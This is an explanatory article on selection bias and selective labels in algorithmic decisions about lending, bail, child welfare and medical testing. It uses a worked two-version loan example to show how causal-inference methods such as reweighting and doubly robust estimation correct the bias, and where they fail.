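# Selection bias in algorithmic decision-making and whether causal inference can measure its effect on outcomes

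## What is selection bias in algorithmic decisions, and which effects does it have?

Selection bias is the error that arises when the cases with known outcomes differ systematically from the cases a conclusion is about. Algorithms that help make decisions about people are especially prone to it because developers build and test them on records of past decisions, and those decisions determined which outcomes became known. Causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with what would happen under a different action, offers ways to correct or at least limit the error.

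Judges, banks and doctors need predictions for everyone they assess, but they observe outcomes for only some of those people. A judge who jails a defendant until trial never learns whether the defendant would have missed the court date or committed a new offence if released. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, and a doctor who orders no test does not find out what it would have shown. *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2023) gives these three examples and others, including hiring, insurance, tax audits and wildlife protection.

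### The basic terms

A *decision rule*, or policy, is any procedure, human or algorithmic, that turns the facts of a case into a decision. Examples are a loan officer's judgement and the rule "lend if the predicted risk of default is below 10 percent". The *record* is the stored data on past cases. For each case, it contains the recorded facts (X), the decision (D), and the outcome (Y) if it was observed.

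A *potential outcome* is what would happen to a person under a given decision, whether or not anyone made that decision. For a loan application, let D = 1 if the lender grants the loan and D = 0 if it refuses. Y(1) is whether the applicant would repay or default if granted the loan. Every applicant has a Y(1), but the lender's records contain it only for those who received the loan. Machine-learning researchers call the outcome that a model should predict a "label", and they use the term *selective labels* when a past decision determines whether the outcome is observed.

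This notation assumes that one person's loan does not affect whether another person repays. It also assumes that the outcome depends only on the decision, not on who or what made it, a condition that D'Amour (2025) identifies as central in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. These assumptions seem plausible when a lender approves one extra applicant, but less so when it doubles its lending in a single town.

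Selective labels cause bias when the reasons behind the past decisions also predict the outcome. If a bank instead approved applicants by lottery, the borrowers would resemble the applicants, and their default rate would be a fair estimate for everyone who applied. Some of the reasons behind a decision are in the record, such as income or earlier loans. Others are *unrecorded information*, meaning facts that influenced the decision and predict the outcome but are missing from the record. Statisticians call these unobserved confounders. For example, a doctor sees how much pain a patient is in, and a judge forms an impression of a defendant's demeanour, but neither enters it in a database.

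Why a bigger database does not help is clearest from a piece of arithmetic that opens Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*. Take all applicants with the same recorded facts x, and let "default" mean that the person would default if given the loan. Then

P(default | x) = P(default | x, approved) × P(approved | x) + P(default | x, refused) × P(refused | x)

Unlimited records would determine three of the four quantities on the right, but not the default rate among refused applicants, because the records contain no information about it. A quantity is *identified* if unlimited data of the available kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. The default rate of all applicants is not identified without an assumption about the refused applicants, and most methods in this field differ mainly in which assumption they add.

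### When the decision changes the outcome

When a lender refuses a loan, its records can't show whether the applicant would have repaid it. Child welfare records seem not to have this gap. Agencies in the United States receive calls about more than four million suspected cases of abuse and neglect a year, and call workers decide which ones to investigate. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) studied risk models for this decision. The outcome was whether someone reports the family again within six months, which is recorded for every call, including those that weren't investigated.

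Every family has a recorded outcome, but for investigated families it is the outcome with an investigation, Y(1), and for all others it is the outcome without one, Y(0). A call worker wants to know Y(0), which shows how much danger the family faces if the agency does nothing. A model fitted to all recorded outcomes mixes the two, so it understates the danger for the families that investigations protected in the past. Testing a model against these outcomes is also misleading. As Coston and colleagues point out, a correct model of Y(0) would appear to perform badly, because its predictions don't come true for the families that the agency helped.

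Y(0), the outcome without an investigation, is missing for every investigated family. This is again a problem of hidden outcomes, but the record shows Y(1), the outcome after an investigation, which is more misleading than a blank. Lending and family investigations still need separate treatment. In lending, only one potential outcome matters, since nobody can default on a loan they never got. An agency that wants to know whom an investigation would *help* needs the difference Y(1) − Y(0), and it can never observe both for the same family. Manski complained in 1988 that researchers were confusing the selection problem, in which they see the outcome only for some people, with the problem of estimating a treatment's effect, in which they see an outcome for everyone but only under the treatment each person got.

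### Confounding and proxy labels

Several other errors occur alongside selection bias, and authors distinguish them differently. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the most systematic classification, which starts with whether the decision affects the outcome. A person's guess about a dish's nutritional content does not change that content, and in such tasks only measurement error can make the label wrong. All five sources of error that the paper identifies can arise when the decision affects the outcome or whether anyone observes it.

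| Source of error | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The recorded outcome differs systematically from the one of interest | Re-arrest stands in for reoffending |
| Intervention effects | The past decision changed the chance of the outcome | Tutoring keeps a struggling student from failing |
| Selective labels | The outcome appears only after one of the possible decisions | Foster placement appears only for calls that the agency investigated |
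| Selection bias | Recorded or unrecorded facts influenced past decisions, so some groups are over- or under-represented | Judges seldom released members of some groups |
| Confounding | Unrecorded facts influenced both the decision and the outcome | A social worker acted on something a caller said |

The categories overlap, as Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge when they describe how selection bias makes selective labels worse. They also use "selection bias" more narrowly than statisticians usually do. In statistics, the term usually covers any distortion that results when "a rule other than simple random sampling" produces the sample (Heckman, 1990).

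Confounding by unrecorded factors can prevent an analyst from removing selection bias with the recorded data. Suppose a bank approved people on recorded income alone. Its borrowers are richer than its applicants, so their default rate underestimates the rate for all applicants. An analyst can correct this selection bias by comparing people with the same income. Now suppose that loan officers also turned away applicants who seemed evasive, without recording it. At any given income, the refused applicants are then worse risks than the approved ones, so comparing people with the same income removes only part of the error.

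Proxy-label error, the first row of the table, can occur even when every outcome is observed. If judges released every defendant, the record of re-arrests would be complete, but it would still reflect where the police patrol as well as who commits crimes. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding information to a model can then worsen its predictions of crime. For example, adding a person's neighbourhood improves predictions of arrest but worsens predictions of crime where policing is uneven and neighbourhood has little to do with behaviour.

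*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) recounts a well-known case from health care. A widely used algorithm predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs, and its scores fitted the costs of Black and white patients about equally well. But Black patients incurred lower costs than white patients with the same needs because they had poorer access to care, and a more direct measure of need revealed large racial disparities. Bail data have both selection bias and a similar problem with the stand-in, because arrests are used to measure offending. Even a perfect correction for selection would recover only how often the police would have arrested the detained defendants if released, not how often the defendants would have offended.

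### Three kinds of missing outcomes

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) notes that selective labels are a special case of missing data. The statistical theory of missing data, which predates concerns about algorithms, classifies missing outcomes by why they are missing.

Outcomes are missing *completely at random* if the decision had nothing to do with the person, as in the lottery. They are missing *at random* if, among cases with the same recorded facts, the decision was unrelated to the potential outcome. The name is unfortunate, since the decisions may follow a strict rule, as long as the rule uses nothing outside the record. Other names for this assumption are unconfoundedness and *selection on recorded information*. It implies

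P(Y(1) = 1 | X, D = 1) = P(Y(1) = 1 | X, D = 0)

so that approved applicants can stand in for refused ones with the same X. Outcomes are missing *not at random* if this fails, typically because of unrecorded information. Balachandar and colleagues assume that medical testing is of this last kind: doctors test the patients who look ill, so tested and untested patients differ even when their files agree. With no further assumption, the untested patients could all have the disease, or none of them could.

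Selection on recorded information is not enough. There must also be *overlap*, which means that every kind of case had some chance of the decision that reveals its outcome. The chance of that decision, given the recorded facts, is called the *approval probability* or propensity score. A bank that refuses everybody below a certain income satisfies selection on recorded information but has no repayment data for those applicants. Coston and colleagues suggest filtering out the cases in which the past decision was nearly certain. This restores overlap, but the conclusions then hold only for the remaining cases.

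We cannot tell from the data which kind of missingness applies, because the cases that would refute the assumption are the ones without outcomes. Coston and colleagues think it may be reasonable to assume selection on recorded information in child welfare, where the data include most of what call workers look at. Liu and colleagues are more sceptical and expect unrecorded information wherever people made the decisions. Their view seems the safer starting point for judges, doctors and loan officers. It is much less convincing where a computer made the past decisions from stored inputs, since the analyst then knows everything that went into them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) covers both possibilities. If judges had information that the algorithm lacked, it derives only *bounds*, the range of values that the data and the stated assumptions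 leave possible. Under selection on recorded information and overlap, it derives a single value.

### How the idea developed

Economists encountered this problem when studying wages, which exist only for people who have a job. According to Manski, until the early 1970s nearly all researchers assumed, in effect, that selection depended only on recorded information. *Sample selection bias as a specification error* (Heckman, 1979) treated the bias as an omitted variable. Among the people who end up in the sample, the average influence of unrecorded factors varies with the recorded ones, and an ordinary regression leaves this term out. Heckman's two-stage method estimates the term and adds it to the regression.

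In medicine, this problem is called verification bias, which Begg and Greenes analysed in 1983. Doctors more often order a definitive examination for patients with a suspicious result on an initial test, so a study of only the examined patients gives a biased estimate of that test's accuracy. Begg and Greenes's correction uses the disease rates among examined patients with positive results and among those with negative results. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the share of positive patients who are ill is unbiased even without correction if only the test result determined who was examined, but is biased if doctors also used other information about the patient.

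Manski (1989), the published version of the 1988 paper, shifted the question from how to estimate the answer to whether the data can determine it. By then, Heckman's approach was no longer regarded as the standard solution. Manski judged that it "trades one set of assumptions for another" and that economists would go on disagreeing because they were willing to make different assumptions. Manski proposed reporting worst-case bounds first.

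*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "selective labels" and brought the issue to machine learning, with bail as the main example. It proposed a method called contraction, which uses the fact that some judges release more defendants than others. Economists use the same fact differently. They treat the judge who happens to hear a case as an *instrument*, meaning something that shifts the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome.

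The separate traditions have since begun to merge. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), on predicting acute heart disease from electrocardiograms, treats verification bias and selective labels as closely related problems. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies neurological patients whose treatment decisions determine whether a recovery is observed, and collects clinicians' best guesses about the unobserved outcomes.

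### Four effects that people may want to measure

"How much selection bias matters" can refer to any of four quantities. Measuring each one requires different data, and one can be large while another is zero.

Selection bias can distort estimates of an algorithm's accuracy, because its performance on cases with known outcomes can differ from its performance on all the cases it will face. Liu and colleagues cite research on credit in which tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresented both the accuracy and the fairness of lending algorithms for the full pool of applicants. Estimates can be too high or too low. Coston and colleagues observe that child welfare agencies more often investigate families with a history of abuse, and that these families have more information on record. A model may therefore separate high from low risks better among them than among the uninvestigated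 families on whom analysts would test it, in which case the test would understate its accuracy. The error causes harm only if someone relies on the estimate, for instance to choose between two products.

**Outcomes under a different rule.** A bank may want to know how many defaults it would have had if an algorithm had made its decisions. A common measure is the *failure rate*, the share of all cases that were approved and then ended badly. D'Amour encountered the problem of estimating it as a graduate student advising a microlending company. Where the algorithm was stricter than the loan officers, the company's repayment data showed whether the borrowers it would have refused defaulted. Where the algorithm would have lent and the officers had not, there was no repayment data to check. The severity of selection bias therefore depends on the proposed rule as much as on the bank's records.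 If the rule only refuses some of the people the bank used to accept, selection doesn't bias the failure rate. The failure rate is also a lender's measure, because it leaves out the good applicants whom a rule refuses. D'Amour notes that the harm from these refusals falls mostly on the applicants.

Selection bias can cause harm when an institution acts on a model trained on selected data. The harm is the difference in defaults, missed diagnoses or needless detentions between using a rule developed from the selected record and using one developed by the same method from complete outcomes. This is the literal meaning of "the effect of selection bias on outcomes", and it is hard to measure because developing the second rule requires the missing outcomes. There are reasons to expect harm. Guerdan and colleagues point to models of re-arrest that do worse for groups whom judges had often denied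 bail, and Balachandar and colleagues warn about patients who seldom get tests because they have poor access to care. But biased predictions need not lead to worse decisions. If a model understates every family's risk by the same proportion and an agency investigates the riskiest tenth, it investigates the same families as it would without the error.

Liu and colleagues argue that using a prediction is an intervention. A risk score affects people only through the decisions it changes, so introducing one is a change of policy, and its effect on real outcomes should be measured against what the institution would have done without it. Even a perfect score changes nothing if caseworkers ignore it. In one experiment the paper describes, caseworkers had a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers but largely ignored it. A score that predicts poorly might still do good by making decisions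 more consistent.

The effect of a risk score can depend heavily on how judges respond to it, as it did in Kentucky. From June 2011, the state required judges to consider a defendant's risk score and to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without a money bond, or give a reason for not doing so. Albright's (2019) before-and-after study, as summarised by Liu and colleagues, found that judges became more lenient overall, but white defendants gained more than Black defendants with the same risk level, by 30 percent in the low-risk group and 62 percent in the moderate-risk group. These figures cover bonds, not court appearances or new offences, and they do not isolate the effect of selection bias. The scores may have been based on selected data, but the gap between defendants with equal scores arose from how judges responded to them, so retraining the model on complete outcomes would not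 necessarily have closed it.

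## Why do recorded outcomes misjudge a new decision rule?

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 loan applications. Half come from people with strong credit files, meaning a long history of repaid debts, and half from people with thin files, which contain little credit history. If everyone received a loan, 50 of the strong-file applicants and 200 of the thin-file applicants would default, which is 25 percent of all applicants. A loan officer approves 400 applicants with strong files and 100 with thin ones.

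How well these 500 borrowers represent the applicants depends on how the officer chose them. In version A of the example, the officer prefers strong files, but the choice among applicants with the same type of file is unrelated to who would default, perhaps because the branch runs out of money on some days. In version B, the officer also interviews every applicant and turns away many who would have defaulted, but keeps no notes, so the information from the interviews is unrecorded.

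| | Strong files | Thin files | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Would default if everyone got a loan | 50 (10%) | 200 (40%) | 250 (25%) |
| Officer approves | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Defaults on approved loans, version A | 40 (10%) | 40 (40%) | 80 (16%) |
| Defaults on approved loans, version B | 24 (6%) | 20 (20%) | 44 (8.8%) |
| Refused applicants who would have defaulted, version A | 10 of 100 | 160 of 400 | 170 of 500 |
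| Refused applicants who would have defaulted, version B | 26 of 100 | 180 of 400 | 206 of 500 |

The lender now considers replacing the officer with a rule that approves all 500 strong files and no thin ones. The rule's true default rate is 10 percent in both versions, because the same 500 people get the loans. To test the rule in advance, the lender looks up the 400 past borrowers with strong files, whom the rule would also have approved.

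| Default rate | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Officer | 16% | 8.8% |
| New rule, according to the record | 10% | 6% |
| New rule, in truth | 10% | 10% |

In version A, the record correctly shows that the rule outperforms the officer. In version B, the rule appears to cut the default rate from 8.8 to 6 percent, but adopting it raises the rate to 10 percent, with 50 defaults compared with the officer's 44.

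The 400 strong-file borrowers in version B had also done well in an interview, which the new rule drops. The 6 percent default rate is correct for a different policy that lends only to people with both a strong file and the officer's approval. If the lender kept the officer and used the rule as a second check, it would make 400 loans and have 24 defaults, provided the officer continued to judge people as before.

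The lender cannot tell from the record which version it is in. Default rates of 6 and 20 percent could come from version B, or equally from a town where those are the true rates for all applicants and the interviews are worthless.

### Stricter and more lenient rules

Moving from the officer to the rule involves two changes. The lender stops lending to the 100 thin-file borrowers and starts lending to the 100 strong-file applicants whom the officer refused. The number of defaults changes accordingly:

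Version A: 80 − 40 + 10 = 50

Version B: 44 − 20 + 26 = 50

The record contains the first two numbers in each line but not the third. It shows how many defaults the lender avoids by dropping applicants with thin files, because those applicants had loans, but it has no information on the 100 newcomers. In version B, the rule beats the officer only if fewer than 20 of the newcomers default. A lender who estimates the rule's default rate from the record assumes that 6 of them will default, but the true number is 26.

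Past records can therefore test a new rule where it is stricter than the old decisions, but not where it is more lenient. D'Amour uses the term "ambiguous set" for the cases that the old decision maker refused but the new rule would approve. The same asymmetry exists in courts. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) could easily work out the effect of jailing a defendant whom a judge had released, but not of releasing one whom a judge had jailed.

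A rule is stricter than the officer only if it refuses everyone the officer refused, and a low approval rate does not ensure this. A rule that approves every second strong file makes 250 loans, half as many as the officer, but about 50 of them go to people the officer refused. In version B, the recorded rate is therefore still 6 percent, while the true rate is 10 percent.

A lender can count the ambiguous set before adopting the new rule, using only that rule and the old decisions. Here the set makes up a fifth of the rule's loans, enough to reverse the comparison with the officer. Collecting more cases of the same kind doesn't help. Even with a million applicants, version B's record would give a precise but wrong figure of 6 percent. A lender can observe the missing outcomes only by lending to people the officer would refuse, which is why the few lenders that have approved applicants at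 random provide a useful benchmark.

### Training and testing on the same record

Developers use recorded outcomes both to train a model and to test it. Selection bias can distort either step, including the test of a well-trained model.

In version A, a model trained on approved loans learns that strong files default at 10 percent and thin files at 40 percent. Both figures are right for all applicants, although the one for thin files is less precise because it comes from only 100 loans. Testing this correct model on approved loans still gives the wrong accuracy. A model's average error is

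average error = Σ (error for cases with recorded facts x) × (share of cases with facts x)

and the shares differ between borrowers and applicants. As *Beyond the Training Distribution* explains, the average should run over the people the model will face. Strong files make up 80 percent of the borrowers but only half of the applicants, and their outcomes are easier to predict.

A prediction's error can be measured as the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment). When the predicted probability p is correct, this error averages p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for strong files and 0.24 for thin ones. The average is 0.12 among borrowers and 0.165 among applicants, so a test on borrowers understates the error among applicants by more than a quarter.

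Another common measure, the *area under the curve* or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The same model has an AUC of 0.68 among version A's borrowers and 0.70 among all applicants, so the borrowers' data understate the model's performance on this measure, though they overstate it on the previous one.

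In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated 10,000 patients and a model that gave each patient's true probability of having a condition. They then hid some of the outcomes in different ways and measured the model's performance on the rest.

| Outcomes that remain known | AUC | Share of flagged patients who have the condition | Predicted probabilities |
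|---|---|---|---|
| A random half | 0.84 | 75% | Look right |
| Mostly hard-to-predict cases | 0.68 | 63% | Look right |
| Mostly easy-to-predict cases | 0.91 | 85% | Look right |
| All patients without the condition, half of those with it | 0.84 | 61% | Look too high |
| All patients with the condition, half of those without it | 0.84 | 86% | Look too low |

The random half gives the true values. In the next two rows, selection depends only on recorded facts, as in version A. Patients with the same facts have the same risk whether or not their outcome is known, so the predicted probabilities remain accurate, but the AUC changes because the mix of easy and hard cases does. In the last two rows, selection depends only on the outcome itself. The spread of scores stays the same among patients with the condition and among those without it, so the AUC does not change. But the condition becomes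 rarer or more common among the known cases, so the predicted probabilities no longer match how often it occurs in them.

Version B has both problems, because the officer used the file and also had a sense of who would default. Ranking borrowers by file type gives an AUC of 0.64 instead of 0.70, and the probabilities are also wrong. These errors are hard to detect because the record distorts training and testing in the same way. A model trained on version B's record learns default rates of 6 and 20 percent, and these match the rates among other borrowers from the same record. A model with the true rates of 10 and 40 percent would appear to greatly exaggerate the risk when tested on that record, so the lender would choose the wrong model.

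Balachandar and colleagues found an example of faulty training in UK Biobank, a large British health database. They studied 54,746 women aged 45 or younger, about half of whom had a mammogram in the following ten years. Among those who did, the risk of breast cancer seemed to rise with age and then fall, although earlier research shows that it doesn't fall. The British screening programme invites women from the age of 50, so younger women who get a mammogram are unusual, with a much higher risk than untested women of the same age. A model learned the false age pattern when it had no outside information about how common the cancer is. Checking the model against other tested women would not have exposed the mistake, because they show the same pattern.

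Selection can also bias a comparison between an established method and a new one. Fertility clinics transfer only the most promising embryos, so they learn whether a pregnancy follows only for those. Kragh and Karstoft (2021), in *Embryo selection with artificial intelligence*, simulated 1,000 embryos and two equally good scoring methods, each with an AUC of 0.76. One method chose which embryos to transfer. Its AUC fell to 0.59 among the transferred embryos, because they all came from the upper half of its scale. The other method's AUC was 0.74 when the two sets of scores were weakly correlated and 0.61 when they were almost the same. The new method's false advantage grows as the established method selects more strictly and as the two methods differ more.

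Kragh and Karstoft reviewed 13 published studies. Eight compared an AI model with embryologists on past data without mentioning this bias, and three of those eight claimed that the AI model was better by a statistically significant margin. The AI models may well have been better, but these comparisons could not establish that. The loan officer in version B is at a similar disadvantage because the new rule's apparent success comes partly from interviews that the officer conducted.

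### Selective testing in medicine

In medicine, the testing error is called verification bias, which Begg and Greenes analysed. The usual measures of a test's accuracy are sensitivity, the share of ill patients who test positive, and specificity, the share of healthy patients who test negative.

The loan example has the same structure if we treat a thin file as a "test" for default. Among all applicants, the test flags 200 of the 250 who would default (a sensitivity of 80 percent) and clears 450 of the 750 who would repay (a specificity of 60 percent). Among version A's borrowers, sensitivity drops to 50 percent and specificity rises to 86 percent. In medicine, the errors usually go the other way. Doctors mostly follow up patients whom the first test flagged, so ill patients whom it missed rarely enter the study, and the test seems more sensitive than it is.

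Developers of medical models often handle missing outcomes by assuming that patients without a test result don't have the disease. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) reports that this is common in models of sepsis and of infections caught in hospital. Developers usually do this because a model trained only on tested patients might apply to very few people.

If the lender in the loan example counted every refused applicant as someone who would have repaid, version A would give 40 defaults among 500 strong files and 40 among 500 thin ones, and the fourfold difference in risk would disappear. In version B, thin files would look slightly safer than strong ones, with a default rate of 4 percent against 4.8 percent.

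Chang and colleagues asked when this practice makes a model rank patients less well in one group than in another. They simulated two groups of equal size and varied how high a patient's risk had to be before a doctor ordered a test. If the groups had the same mix of patients and the same disease patterns, unequal testing produced no gap in AUC. If one group had more high-risk patients, the gap grew as doctors tested that group less. Undertesting the lower-risk group produced a gap of 0.01 at most, because that group had fewer cases to miss. Gaps also appeared when the disease had different signs in each group, as heart attacks do in women and men, and doctors did not test according to each group's own pattern of risk.

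Even when the gap is zero, a model that ranks patients equally well in both groups can understate everyone's risk, because missed cases in both groups are counted as healthy.

Chang and colleagues also looked for unequal testing in MIMIC-IV, a Boston hospital's database that many medical AI researchers use. They compared 337,630 admissions of white patients with 80,293 admissions of Black patients. For seven of nine common tests, including blood cultures and chest X-rays, doctors tested Black patients significantly less often. Assuming that untested patients don't have the disease therefore erases outcomes at different rates in the two groups. The difference in testing doesn't prove undertesting, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge, because the groups may have arrived with different conditions.

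**Using a model can hide its successes.** Corbin and colleagues also used real records from Stanford's hospitals and clinics to train three models that predict the results of common laboratory tests (hematocrit, troponin I and sodium). They trained each model on 40,000 past tests and evaluated it on another 10,000 from 2020. The models were intended to alert doctors not to order a test when its result was nearly certain.

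They then simulated the alert by deleting the results of tests it would have prevented. The remaining tests had results that were hard to predict, and the measured AUC fell up to 20 percent below the true value. A hospital monitoring the model might conclude that it had deteriorated and switch it off, even though it was working as intended. The simulation assumes that doctors obey every alert. If they ignored some, more of the easily predicted results would stay on record, though not necessarily a representative selection.

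**Reversed predictions.** *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* reports a larger failure in a study of acute coronary syndrome (a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart). An electrocardiogram (ECG) gives early evidence, but confirming the diagnosis takes an invasive examination with a catheter. The study used data from an American emergency department, including 2,437 visits with catheterisation and 65,854 with neither catheterisation nor a stress test.

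They trained three ECG models on the catheterised patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass operation within ten days. The AUC among these patients was between 0.740 and 0.770. The untested patients had no confirmed diagnosis, so the researchers checked whether the scores predicted a major cardiac event within 30 days. The AUC for this group was between 0.381 and 0.478, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so patients with higher scores tended to have fewer events.

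Selective testing can produce such a reversal when an ECG cannot show some forms of the disease. A patient with a reassuring ECG usually gets a catheter examination only if something else worries the doctor, such as the symptoms or a blood test. For a form of the disease that leaves no trace on the ECG, Bayes' rule gives

odds of hidden disease among tested patients = odds in all patients × P(tested | ECG, hidden disease) / P(tested | ECG, no hidden disease)

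In the study's simulation of highly selective testing, 70 percent of the disease is of this hidden kind, which the ECG cannot show. The ratio at the end is about 6 for the most reassuring ECG and 1 for the most alarming. Among tested patients, 75 percent of those with the most reassuring ECG have the disease, compared with 56 percent of those with the most alarming one. Among untested patients, the figures are 14 percent and 56 percent. A model that learns the tested patients' risks perfectly will therefore rank the untested patients in nearly the reverse order, with an AUC of 0.38 among them. This reversal occurs only when testing is selective and the ECG misses some of the disease.

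To see whether real data fit this explanation, the researchers trained more models on 14,367 ECGs from Chongqing in China, where every patient had had the catheter examination, and applied them to the untested American patients. Models of three overlapping types of heart attack, most of which show up more clearly on an ECG, predicted cardiac events reasonably well, with AUCs from 0.680 to 0.709. A model of unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUC of 0.310. The share of patients who had an event fell from 34.3 percent in the lowest tenth of its scores to 5.7 percent in the highest tenth.

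The successful models show that ECGs contain information about which untested patients will have an event, so an unpredictable outcome does not fully explain the main models' failure. It is less certain how much of the failure comes from selection, because the outcome changed along with the patients, from stents and bypasses to cardiac events. Unstable angina also excludes damage to the heart muscle by definition, so a model of it may partly learn to recognise people who are not having a heart attack. Among the catheterised American patients, that model already tended to give lower scores to those who had the same cardiac events (AUC 0.402), which selection into testing alone would not obviously explain.

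## Can reweighting remove the bias when all relevant information was recorded?

In version A of the loan example, the borrowers are unrepresentative of the applicants only because too many of them have strong files. The lender knows how many strong and thin files it received, so it can correct the distortion by giving each thin-file borrower more weight. Statisticians have several methods for doing this, all of which require both overlap and selection on recorded information. They all fail in version B, where nothing from the officer's interviews was recorded.

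### From the borrowers to all applicants

Suppose the lender wants to know what share of all applicants would default if everyone got a loan, P(Y(1) = 1). Three steps lead from this unseen quantity to one that the lender can compute. It begins by splitting the applicants according to their recorded facts x:

P(Y(1) = 1) = Σ P(Y(1) = 1 | x) × P(x)

This is only arithmetic. The record shows P(x), the share of applicants with each set of facts, because refused applicants also have files. Selection on recorded information then allows approved applicants to stand in for everyone with the same facts:

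P(Y(1) = 1 | x) = P(Y(1) = 1 | x, approved)

Finally, an approved applicant's recorded outcome Y is the outcome with a loan:

P(Y(1) = 1 | x, approved) = P(Y = 1 | x, approved)

Overlap matters here because the right-hand side would be an average over nobody if the officer had never approved anyone with facts x. Putting the steps together gives

P(Y(1) = 1) = Σ P(Y = 1 | x, approved) × P(x)

In version A, this is 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.25, the true default rate. The borrowers' raw rate is 16 percent because it weights the same two default rates by the wrong shares, 0.8 and 0.2.

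The same steps work for anything the lender can calculate from a case's facts and outcome, such as the squared error of a prediction. Reweighting version A's borrowers raises the model's average squared error from 0.12 to the correct 0.165. To test a new rule, the lender needs only the outcomes of people the rule would approve, so overlap has to hold only for those people. For example, the lender can test a rule that approves every strong file and no thin ones even if the officer never lent to anyone with a thin file.

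### Three estimators

With only two types of file, the lender can count the approvals and defaults for each type. Real records often hold hundreds of facts about each person, and few applicants match exactly, so analysts have to fit models. Let m(x) be the default rate among approved applicants with facts x, let π(x) be the probability that an applicant with facts x is approved, and let m̂ and π̂ be the fitted estimates of m and π.

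Outcome modelling uses only m̂. The analyst fits it to the approved applicants, predicts the outcome of all n applicants, including the refused ones, and averages the predictions:

(1/n) Σ m̂(Xᵢ)

Inverse-probability weighting uses only π̂. It adds up the outcomes of approved applicants, each divided by that person's approval probability:

(1/n) Σ DᵢYᵢ / π̂(Xᵢ)

The officer approved 80 percent of strong files and 20 percent of thin files, so each strong-file borrower represents 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 applicants and each thin-file borrower represents 1 / 0.2 = 5. Version A's record gives 40 × 1.25 + 40 × 5 = 250 defaults among 1,000 applicants, a default rate of 25 percent. The method works because the average of DY among people with facts x is π(x)m(x), and dividing by π(x) leaves m(x).

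The *doubly robust* estimator combines the two. It starts with the model's predictions and adds the weighted errors of those predictions in the cases where the analyst can see the outcome:

(1/n) Σ [ m̂(Xᵢ) + (Dᵢ / π̂(Xᵢ)) × (Yᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ)) ]

Suppose the lender uses a crude model that predicts a 16 percent chance of default for everyone, or 160 defaults among the 1,000 applicants. Among the 400 strong-file borrowers, it predicts 64 defaults but 40 occurred, an error of −24, or −30 after weighting by 1.25. Among the 100 thin-file borrowers, it predicts 16 defaults but 40 occurred, an error of +24, or +120 after weighting by 5. Adding the weighted errors to the original prediction gives a corrected total of 160 − 30 + 120 = 250 defaults.

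If the approval model is instead crude and gives everyone a 50 percent chance of approval, every weight is 2. These weights are wrong, but a default model that correctly predicts 10 and 40 percent has an average error of zero in each group, so the weighted errors also average zero.

| Default model | Approval model | Outcome modelling | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 250 | 250 | 250 |
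| Wrong (16% for all) | Right | 160 | 250 | 250 |
| Right | Wrong (50% for all) | 250 | 160 | 250 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 160 | 160 | 160 |

A short calculation shows that this is no accident. Among applicants with facts x, a share π(x) got a loan and their outcomes average m(x), so the doubly robust formula averages m̂(x) + (π(x) / π̂(x)) × (m(x) − m̂(x)). Subtracting the true value m(x) leaves

error = average of (m̂(X) − m(X)) × (1 − π(X) / π̂(X))

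The first factor is zero if the outcome model is right, and the second is zero if the approval model is right. If either model is right, the estimator is *consistent*, meaning it approaches the true value as the amount of data grows.

The product of the errors also helps when both models are slightly wrong, because it is much smaller than either error. This lets analysts use flexible machine-learning models, whose errors shrink slowly as the sample size n grows. If each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), their product shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), the rate of ordinary sampling error, and the usual confidence intervals remain valid. The analyst has to fit the models on one part of the data and compute the estimate on another, so that the models are corrected with outcomes they were not fitted to.

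When both models are badly wrong, their errors multiply and can make the doubly robust estimate worse than using either model alone. In *Rescuing double robustness*, Testa, Chiaromonte and Roeder (2025) repeated a well-known simulation design that Kang and Schafer published in 2007. The true average is 210, and the analyst sees only distorted versions of the variables that affect the outcome and its chance of being observed. Over 1,000 runs with 1,000 cases each, the root mean squared error was 1.7 for outcome modelling, 11.1 for weighting and 77.6 for the doubly robust estimator. With 200 cases per run, the doubly robust figure was 21.9, so more data made it worse. The median error in the larger samples was only 5.3, which suggests that a minority of runs with very large errors accounted for most of the 77.6.

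Testa and colleagues propose limiting the correction so that the result stays in or near the range between the two simpler estimates. This cut the error from 77.6 to 2.2, though outcome modelling alone still did slightly better in that design. The doubly robust estimator is a sensible default because analysts seldom know which of their models to trust. They should still compute all three estimates, because a doubly robust result far outside the range of the other two may be unreliable.

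### The same weights in version B

The officer in version B approved the same numbers of strong and thin files, so the weights are still 1.25 and 5. The weighted record gives 24 × 1.25 + 20 × 5 = 130 defaults, or 13 percent, but the true rate is 25 percent. The borrowers' raw default rate was 8.8 percent, so weighting removes about a quarter of the error, the part that comes from the mix of files, and leaves the part that comes from the interviews.

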